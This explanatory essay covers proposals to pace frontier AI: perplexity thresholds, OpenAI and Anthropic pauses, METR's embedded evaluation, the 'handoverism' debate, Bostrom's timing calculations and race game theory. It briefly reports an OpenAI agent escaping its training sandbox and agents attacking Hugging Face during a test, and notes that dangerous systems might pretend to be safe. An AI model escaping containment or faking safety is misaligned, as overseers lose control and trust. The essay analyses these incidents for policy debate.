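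As a remedy, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies could report bits per byte, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This measure divides the model's total uncertainty by the length of the text in bytes instead of by the number of tokens. If the passage is 12 bytes long, both models score log₂ 64 ÷ 12, or 0.5 bits per byte.

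This doesn't solve the problem of test data. A model does better on text that resembles what it trained on, and companies train and test on different material. OpenAI's main test set is its own internal code, which rivals can't normally use. Microsoft, which cuts text into the same tokens as OpenAI, got permission to use it and so could report a directly comparable score. Its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

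Models with slightly different scores can differ greatly in ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. An error of a few hundredths, perhaps from mismatched data, could therefore determine whether a company was allowed to continue.

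Pachocki admits that perplexity also misses gains from teaching a model to reason step by step. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would barely have held back GPT-5.2, which was far more capable. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, so it is hard to tell how much further improvement is possible. Other tests could solve some of these problems, but OpenAI hasn't named one that would measure its limits "relative to people".

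Pachocki wants companies to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects AI to also help with this safety work, but probably not fast enough to keep up with a rapid series of better training methods, which he thinks could come as soon as 2027.

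### What the companies have done

In July 2026, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Zvi) describes it as a call to prepare to pace frontier AI development in case that became necessary. By early September, Pachocki was saying much the same. *pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

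OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models later that month, after an agent escaped its isolated training environment. The company says it used the pause for safety and security work, at a "real competitive cost". Its November post doesn't give the length of the pause or the size of the cost. OpenAI also complains that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, which is one reason it wants shared ones.

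Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January so that it could improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied by January. Amodei calls it "substantial" because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But he adds in a footnote, cited in Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, that smaller-scale work continues and will make up part of the lost time.

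Anthropic is also testing a shorter version of its proposed waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, its staff will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work. If this were the only limit, a company could in theory still go through 26 generations of models a year, so the trial does more to test whether a wait is workable than to slow development. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

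Outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" before 30 November, in the share prospectus it filed in October. That makes the delay more believable, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

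Anthropic had dropped a stronger promise in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models, used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

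Companies' safety policies were always likely to change. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, compared early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tests and improves, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). That fairly defends changes based on new evidence about danger, but a rival's progress is not evidence about whether a model is safe. OpenAI tied with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index in October, so the exception would probably have applied then. Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, which counts in its favour, but the episode also shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise that only it enforces.

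The closest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and an auditor's report would not by itself make any of them slow down.

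### What the evaluators can see

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei promised evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions "mostly comparable" to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic worries that the design could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company will generally try to share the design, after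 internal approval, when the stakes are high enough.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can insist on removing certain narrow kinds of information, but METR can then object in public without revealing what was removed. These terms are better than the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers published. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

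METR got most of the access Amodei promised, though Zvi thinks the companies have fallen short because they have intellectual property to protect. The public sees much less than METR does. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of the report on its research speed.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, but he still prefers six evaluators to none.

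### Self-interest and enforcement

Bank examiners also have legal backing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that monitoring works in banking because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that support either to be outmatched or to take jobs at the companies they evaluate, where the pay is far higher. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

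Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and in its study of Anthropic it gave very little weight to some of the company's most flattering figures.

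The arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is harder to reconcile with that standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. The American Conservative describes this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion, which is not what the announcement says. But Anthropic chose its evaluator, made it a business partner, and admits that there is no settled system for funding such work.

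Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any that got in its way. The American Conservative similarly predicts that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic from new competitors, which would find the costs harder to bear. Amodei's law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would escape it, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would still face costs that Anthropic has already begun to pay. On the other hand, the law would let authorities block Anthropic's own training runs, and Amodei wants to keep the company liable for harm. A company that only wanted protection from rivals would have little reason to ask for either.

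Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence for Karpf's suspicion. Zvi quotes its warning that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A company can sincerely want rules for everyone while promising investors nothing about its own speed. But in that case the essays should be read as proposals for a law, not as commitments.

No such law is close to passing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown. Constantin notes that OpenAI hasn't said where its first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Amodei gives a number for the waiting period, but not for the capability levels at which a regulator could intervene.

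On enforcement, he replies that passing laws takes time, so companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. He agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Zvi supports the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework written for a Californian law and another that it keeps for itself. A company could meet a legal duty to assess risks with a report that reveals very little.

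Companies disagree about what should slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay but said research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This might reduce misuse, but it would not address recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies. Amodei's proposed law would cover internal use for that reason.

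### When people can no longer follow the systems

Even if pacing works and every model is safe when its developers build it, AI systems may at some point understand things that nobody can explain to a person. People would then have to decide how far to rely on the systems' judgment. Critics use the term "handoverism" for planning to let AI systems take charge at that point, and they accuse the companies of drifting towards it.

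The accusation became public when Axios reported that executives at rival companies were pushing back against an idea it described as widespread at Anthropic, that people should hand over some of their decisions to a superintelligence. Zvi, who quotes the exchange, thinks this description is uncharitable, because anyone who lets an AI write code already lets it make some decisions.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said that turning government over to AI would be a terrible idea even if AI governed better, for the same reason that efficiency doesn't justify a dictatorship. He distinguishes this from letting an AI drive a car or design a cancer drug, which he thinks is often worthwhile. But he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, and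 he warns that people may not be able to trust AI systems that do alignment research.

Zvi confirms that this matches Amodei's earlier public statements. The closest he found to a contrary statement was a 2023 Anthropic slide, which he doubts Amodei approved.

The distinction between governing and doing tasks is sensible, but it may not hold for long. A minister who can't follow an AI system's reasoning, but has seen it outperform every human adviser, will probably do what it recommends, even though the decision is formally hers. The people who decide whether to train the next model could end up in the same position. A computer could check every line of Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so mathematicians could trust the result without following the argument. Nobody has a similar way to check advice on whether a new model is safe.

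Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and by keeping the trustworthy ones ahead. He says companies will not manage this on their current path and that it would require a cap on the rate of progress, though he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants companies to report to governments how much of their research AI has taken over, so that officials at least have warning before a handover.

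Zvi summarizes the companies' position as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks they know a handover would be unpopular and a poor solution, but have nothing better to offer than the hope that new ideas, some of them from AI, will turn up in time. The only alternative he considers less doomed is not building superintelligence.

OpenAI's proposal contains a possible answer. If developers may pass a threshold only while people can still monitor the systems, then progress has to stop wherever monitoring fails until it catches up. If it never did, OpenAI's promise to put human control before superintelligence would mean a permanent ban on going further, and the company would have to give up some of the most valuable products it could sell.

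## The case for building it soon

People will keep dying during any ban or slowdown. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a safe superintelligence might find treatments for both. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for that chance, and concludes that even a very high risk often would be. This shocked some people who had learned about the dangers from his earlier work.

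Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter morally. In practice, he counts people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Nearly all of his argument depends on that choice.

### A risky operation

Bostrom thinks AI development is like bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this comparison to the one some critics make with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation might kill her at once, but if it works she gains many years in better health. She can sensibly accept a risk that would be mad for a healthy person, or wait a short time for a better surgeon.

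The simplest version of the argument compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of 40 years left, roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Average remaining life would then be about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

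Suppose x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching gives more if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 0.971.

The arithmetic behind the often-quoted 97% figure is correct. Even with a 95% chance that everyone dies, the average is 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 years, which is more than 40.

The result depends on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, the highest acceptable risk would be 67%. The assumption that everybody gets the treatment matters less than one might expect. If only one person in ten got it, the average would still be 176 years and the highest acceptable risk would be 77%.

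Few supporters of restraint want to wait forever, though, so this comparison is little help in judging a slowdown or a temporary ban. For that, we need to know how quickly waiting makes the launch safer.

### How long to wait

Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and m the chance that an average person dies in the coming year without superintelligence. If the world waits a year, a share m of people die. They would have got their long lives only if the launch had succeeded, so the loss is m × (1 − p). The survivors gain from whatever the year's research takes off p. They also get one ordinary year before the gamble, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize. So another year's wait is worthwhile if

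fall in p > m × (1 − p) − 1/1,400.

Bostrom sets m at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match an average of 40 remaining years. If the risk is 20%, the year's research then has to cut it by about 1.9 percentage points.

He assumes that safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. If that fraction is g, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r = −ln(1 − g). The best waiting time is the point at which the gain from another moment's delay no longer covers its cost:

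t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m + r) / (m − 1/1,400)].

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a wait of 1.7 years if research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, because most of the risk is soon gone. It gives 9.4 years if research removes 10% a year. If research removes 1% a year, it gives no wait, because more people would die during a delay than the safer launch would be expected to save.

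Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is a discount rate, which makes a year of life count for less the further away it is. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. Discounting reduces the possible gain much more than the possible loss, so it makes sense to wait longer.

He also allows for life being better after a successful launch, which favours going sooner. But however good life would be afterwards, people have to survive the launch to enjoy it, so it can be worth waiting for better odds. The prospect of a better life also changes the effect of discounting, because an impatient person doesn't want to put off a much better life.

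Finally, extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Using estimates from health economics, Bostrom assumes that doubling someone's years makes them only about 1.67 times as valuable. This makes the gamble on superintelligence less attractive and lengthens the best wait before building it.

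The table gives the waits that Bostrom's formulas produce if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after success | No wait | 6.7 years |
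| Diminishing value of extra years | About 1 year | 8.4 years |

These waits don't make the launch safe. In the bottom right-hand case, people would go ahead with about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

The waits also depend heavily on the 2.5% death rate, which Carlsmith thinks is much too high. With his figure of 0.75%, a year's wait at a 20% risk has to cut the risk by just over half a percentage point to be worthwhile, instead of 1.9 points. When the risk is low, it has to cut it by about 0.7 points.

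Bostrom's death rate is reasonable as a lifetime average, but most people die old, so it exaggerates how many would die during a short wait. At 2.5% a year, 22% of people would die within ten years, compared with about 7% at 0.75%. Using 0.75% in his first formula lengthens the wait in the 20% case from eight months to about 11 years. The 11-year figure is somewhat too high, because the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged. Even so, the lower rate changes his argument for haste into one for a substantial delay.

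Better medicine would also reduce the number of deaths during a wait. Bostrom gives an example in which ageing-related decline slows by 90% five years from now, without superintelligence. A 50-year wait would then involve about as many deaths as 9.5 years at present death rates (5 + 45 × 0.1). He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is decades away. Ordinary medical research, perhaps with help from weaker AI, is therefore a partial alternative to launching early, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is to succeed in time.

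### Hurry first, pause later

So far the calculation has assumed that someone could launch a superintelligence today. Nobody can, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time before a system is capable enough and a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers could then examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with their work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then slower progress as researchers ran out of easy problems.

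With these assumptions, the best pause is often a few months or a few years. If people could control how soon the capability arrived, it would often be best to speed that up, so that they reached the productive period earlier. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks the world might also become more dangerous around that time, for example if nearly superintelligent systems helped people make biological weapons, which is another reason to keep the pause short.

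His advice conflicts with Amodei's wish to slow development before models become that capable. But Amodei also thinks people can learn more about alignment from stronger models. They disagree mainly about when models become useful enough to study and too dangerous to move beyond quickly.

A late pause is useful only if developers can safely contain a dangerous system before they deploy it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. If a much more capable system could break out of a test, the most dangerous moment might come before the pause began. Companies could also use an undeployed system to build its successor, so they would have to pause that work too.

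Bostrom also models what people could learn from testing. He supposes that the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. If the first test came before any safety work, a pass would lower the average estimate to about 20% and a fail would raise it to about 80%. Under the best plan, people would launch fairly soon after a run of good results and keep working after bad ones, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

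This assumes that the most dangerous systems usually fail safety tests, which conflicts with Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* that they might pretend to be safe. If he was right, we would learn much less about those systems from a pass. The case for hurrying to build the capability and then pausing would also be weaker, because the main reason to hurry is what people could learn from the finished system.

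### Who counts

Among people alive today, the best launch date varies widely. If launching now carries a 20% risk, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to wait a year only if doing so cuts the launch risk by at least about 8 percentage points. A 20-year-old should be willing to wait for almost any reduction. Bostrom adds that poor or miserable people have less to lose and more to gain, so a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch earlier than his other calculations suggest.

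He considers the reply that people who reach about seventy have already had a full life, which would favour the young and a later launch. He thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, but much weaker evidence that they would risk everyone else's life to do so.

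Counting people who don't exist yet makes a much bigger difference. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He supposed that about 10¹⁰ people could live around each of its roughly 10¹³ stars, for a total of 10²³. If that many could live in each century, every second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

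Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although the argument seems to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a 1% chance of losing it is as bad as a certain delay of ten million years, and he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth an even longer delay. His practical rule for someone who wants as much total happiness as possible was "Minimize existential risk!"

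By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. In practice the threshold is much higher, because something else could destroy humanity during the wait. On Carlsmith's estimate of those other dangers, it is about 0.1 points. Someone counting only people alive today might demand 0.7 points, so two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to wait another year.

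The two papers are more consistent than they look. In 2003 Bostrom already wrote that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive would die of old age before the benefits arrived. The 2026 paper quantifies that tradeoff.

A compromise between the two views is hard to find, because if we add up lives at all, even a very small weight on each future person makes future people matter far more in total than people alive today. Suppose we count each future person as only a billionth as important as someone alive today. The 10²³ people who might live in a single distant century would still matter about ten thousand times as much as today's eight billion. Many people see that as a reason to distrust adding up lives this way. But someone can reject the method and still think human extinction would be terrible for reasons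 beyond the deaths of the last people, such as the end of everything humanity has been building.

Neither view fits what governments do. They spend far more on current citizens than on people who will live in a thousand years, but they also plan to keep nuclear waste safe for people not yet born. A purely person-affecting view also implies, particularly oddly, that nothing is wrong in itself with a plan that gives everyone alive today a long and happy life and leaves nobody after them.

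### What the critics say

Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today, a restriction that the Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls a "deniability clause". He worries that readers will take the paper as advice to rush, and that Bostrom can then say he was only exploring one moral view. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave future generations for a later paper that may come too late.

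Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In online replies to critics, he added that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a reasonable moral outlook. He also denied that his simple rule makes a 97% risk of extinction "acceptable", saying it shows only that launching would increase average life expectancy on the stated assumptions. These are fair answers about what the calculations prove. But he opens the paper by comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery without qualification, and many people will remember that comparison but not the assumptions.

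The comparison with surgery also has weaknesses. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would put billions of people at risk without asking them. Häggström thinks a launch should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The patient's family and country also survive a failed operation, but a failed launch could kill everyone. Although everyone alive today will die without a cure for ageing, humanity as a whole can survive without one.

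In a footnote, Bostrom says that the chance of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Under his simple rule, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Most people would be horrified by an offer to kill nearly eight billion people so that about 240 million could live for centuries. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer that offer to the gamble, because the survivors could carry on. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to advance, and that his simple rule leaves out fairness. Both points are reasonable, but they show that we can't use life expectancy alone to decide which risks are right to take.

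Häggström also doubts that the calculations reflect what people want. He thinks an ordinary person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking to live to 1,000, wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%. Carlsmith similarly argues from behaviour that if Bostrom's calculations described people's interests correctly, everyone should already be obsessed with surviving until a safe superintelligence arrives, and almost nobody is. Supporters of building soon could answer that few people believe such long lives are possible, and that people might behave very differently if a treatment existed. That is plausible, but it is a reason to find out what people would choose before taking the risk for them.

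Bostrom considers that people care about one another. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That works for living relatives, but it leaves out people's wish to have descendants or for humanity to continue. Those who have this wish have a reason to wait, and nobody's wish for an earlier launch cancels it.

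### Restraint and concentrated power

Someone who rejects the person-affecting view might still oppose restraint because of what enforcing it would involve. Bostrom lists many ways an attempted pause could go wrong. For example, it might come too early and discredit later pauses, or it might exempt the armed forces and so push AI research towards weapons. Computers and methods might keep improving during the pause, making progress more explosive when it ended. The most serious danger on his list is that controls strong enough to stop AI everywhere might lead towards a totalitarian world.

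The risks of restraint depend on the form it takes. A company that is ahead can use its lead for safety work without any new authority, and the pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive, but today's short leads leave little time for it. A government moratorium can last longer, but it gives officials more power and could outlive its purpose. A tightly enforced international ban would stop development everywhere, so a mistake in its rules would affect every country.

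Such a ban might also last too long without anyone intending it. Bostrom suggests that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, it may always suit them personally to wait a few more decades. Their successors may then have the same reasons to wait.

Carlsmith gives a more detailed account of how restraint could concentrate power. He wants a neutral third party to certify AI projects, which could work within one country, but no such party exists between rival countries. Whoever decides when an American or Chinese project is safe enough to continue may need to see its secret methods, and each country would fear that the other's inspectors would take those methods home.

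The rivals could end the race by sharing everything and merging their work into a single project, or one country could become so powerful that it can force the others to stop. Either would put the world's most advanced AI under one authority. Checking that nobody was secretly improving AI methods could also require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He also worries that restraint could cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states.

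These are strong objections to some plans for restraint, but a race concentrates power too. If one company or government reaches superintelligence well before the rest, it may be able to dominate them, with no agreement on how to use that power. Carlsmith points out that slower development would leave more time to build checks on whoever controls advanced AI. Even governments that don't believe humans could lose control of AI might join an agreement to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. The agreement could divide authority among several independent bodies, require them to publish their decisions, and expire unless its members renewed it.

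An authority that enforces a ban on everyone, including itself, also lacks superintelligence, the tool that would make a tyranny hardest to remove. It would still depend on inspectors, soldiers and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate, whereas a government with a loyal superintelligence might not need them. So a ban that binds its enforcers probably carries less risk of permanent tyranny than a race with a clear winner. The comparison changes if the enforcers keep more powerful AI than they allow anyone else. Carlsmith is especially worried by plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, enforces restraint through AI-powered military dominance.

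## Whether competition makes restraint unrealistic

A developer that stops on its own may only change who builds superintelligence, because its rivals will carry on. Stopping may even make things worse, since the developers most willing to stop are probably the most careful. A developer that drops out also loses influence over safety standards and the income that pays for its safety research.

The argument also applies to countries. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, the first superintelligence might belong to an authoritarian government that could use it to stay in power permanently. Carlsmith favours restraint, but he thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Trump's version of the argument, "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name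 for AI.

This is a strong argument against stopping alone. Whether rivals could stop together depends partly on whether each would still want to race if it expected the others to hold back.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a number µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

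A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions gives a team an advantage equal to the largest possible capability gap between two teams. If µ is 10, dropping them gains the team very little by comparison.

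The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

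s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team wins. With a lead of Δ over the second team and a level of enmity e between teams, it can maintain a safety level of Δ/e. If it took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions enough to overtake it. A lead of 0.3 therefore allows a safety level of only 0.3 at full enmity (e = 1), but 0.6 at half enmity (e = 0.5).

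The table gives the chance of disaster that the formulas produce when µ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams never reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

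Less intuitively, teams are safest when they don't know their own or their rivals' progress, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to neglect safety. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build. Developers now publish their test scores within days of one another, so the last column of the table has become more realistic.

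That doesn't necessarily count against letting outside evaluators into AI companies. The information in the model is about capability, while much of evaluators' work is checking whether a company keeps its safety promises, which the model doesn't include. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which is too pessimistic. A company whose agents damage its customers' systems will lose those customers, so some safety work pays for itself. More importantly, the model lets teams choose how carefully to race but doesn't let them stay out. A simpler two-player game includes that option.

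### When holding back pays

Suppose two countries can each race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If one builds superintelligence safely, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each wins half the time. In a catastrophe, each country loses 50, and the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one country races or both do. These payoffs are invented, but they show how the best choice changes with the risk.

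At a 2% risk, a country that races alone can expect 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8. The table gives the other results, calculated the same way.

| Your choice | Risk | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 2% | 6 | −1 |
| Race | 2% | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Hold back | 20% | 6 | −10 |
| Race | 20% | −2 | −6 |

At a 2% risk, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 3.9, though each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back won't solve it, because each side gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than 4.9 for racing would solve it, if someone could impose one.

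At a 20% risk, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, since 6 is better than −2. If it expects its rival to race, it should race, since −6 is better than −10. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Neither side wants to cheat on an agreement that the other is keeping, so they mainly need confidence in each other.

With these payoffs, the game changes at a risk of 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers' median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question described it, so the medians fall on either side of that threshold. The survey didn't cover the risk from racing, but its results suggest that well-informed people could disagree about which game they are in.

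The trust a country needs also depends on the risk. If the risk is 20%, holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks there is more than a one in three chance its rival will do the same. If the risk is 10%, the country needs to be about 69% sure. A country that sees less risk in racing therefore needs stronger guarantees before it will stop.

The two sides might also disagree about the risk, in which case the more confident one can start a race that the other considers a disaster. If one government believes the risk is 2%, it will race. The other may believe it is 20%, but its best response to a rival that races is to race as well.

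Carlsmith makes the same point with a different example. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to superintelligence alone, 60% if your rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing anyway, you have a reason to try to beat it. But if it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning might not be worth that.

He worries that governments will talk themselves into the bad outcome. If each says that the other will obviously cheat, each gives the other a reason to race. He also describes a more hopeful case, in which a second racer adds to the danger because its alignment work might fail even if its rival's succeeds. In the game above, if one racer creates a 20% risk and two create more than about 27%, a country should hold back even when its rival is racing.

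But Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real situation favours restraint. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will race no matter what others do, and may not want an agreement even if everybody would keep it.

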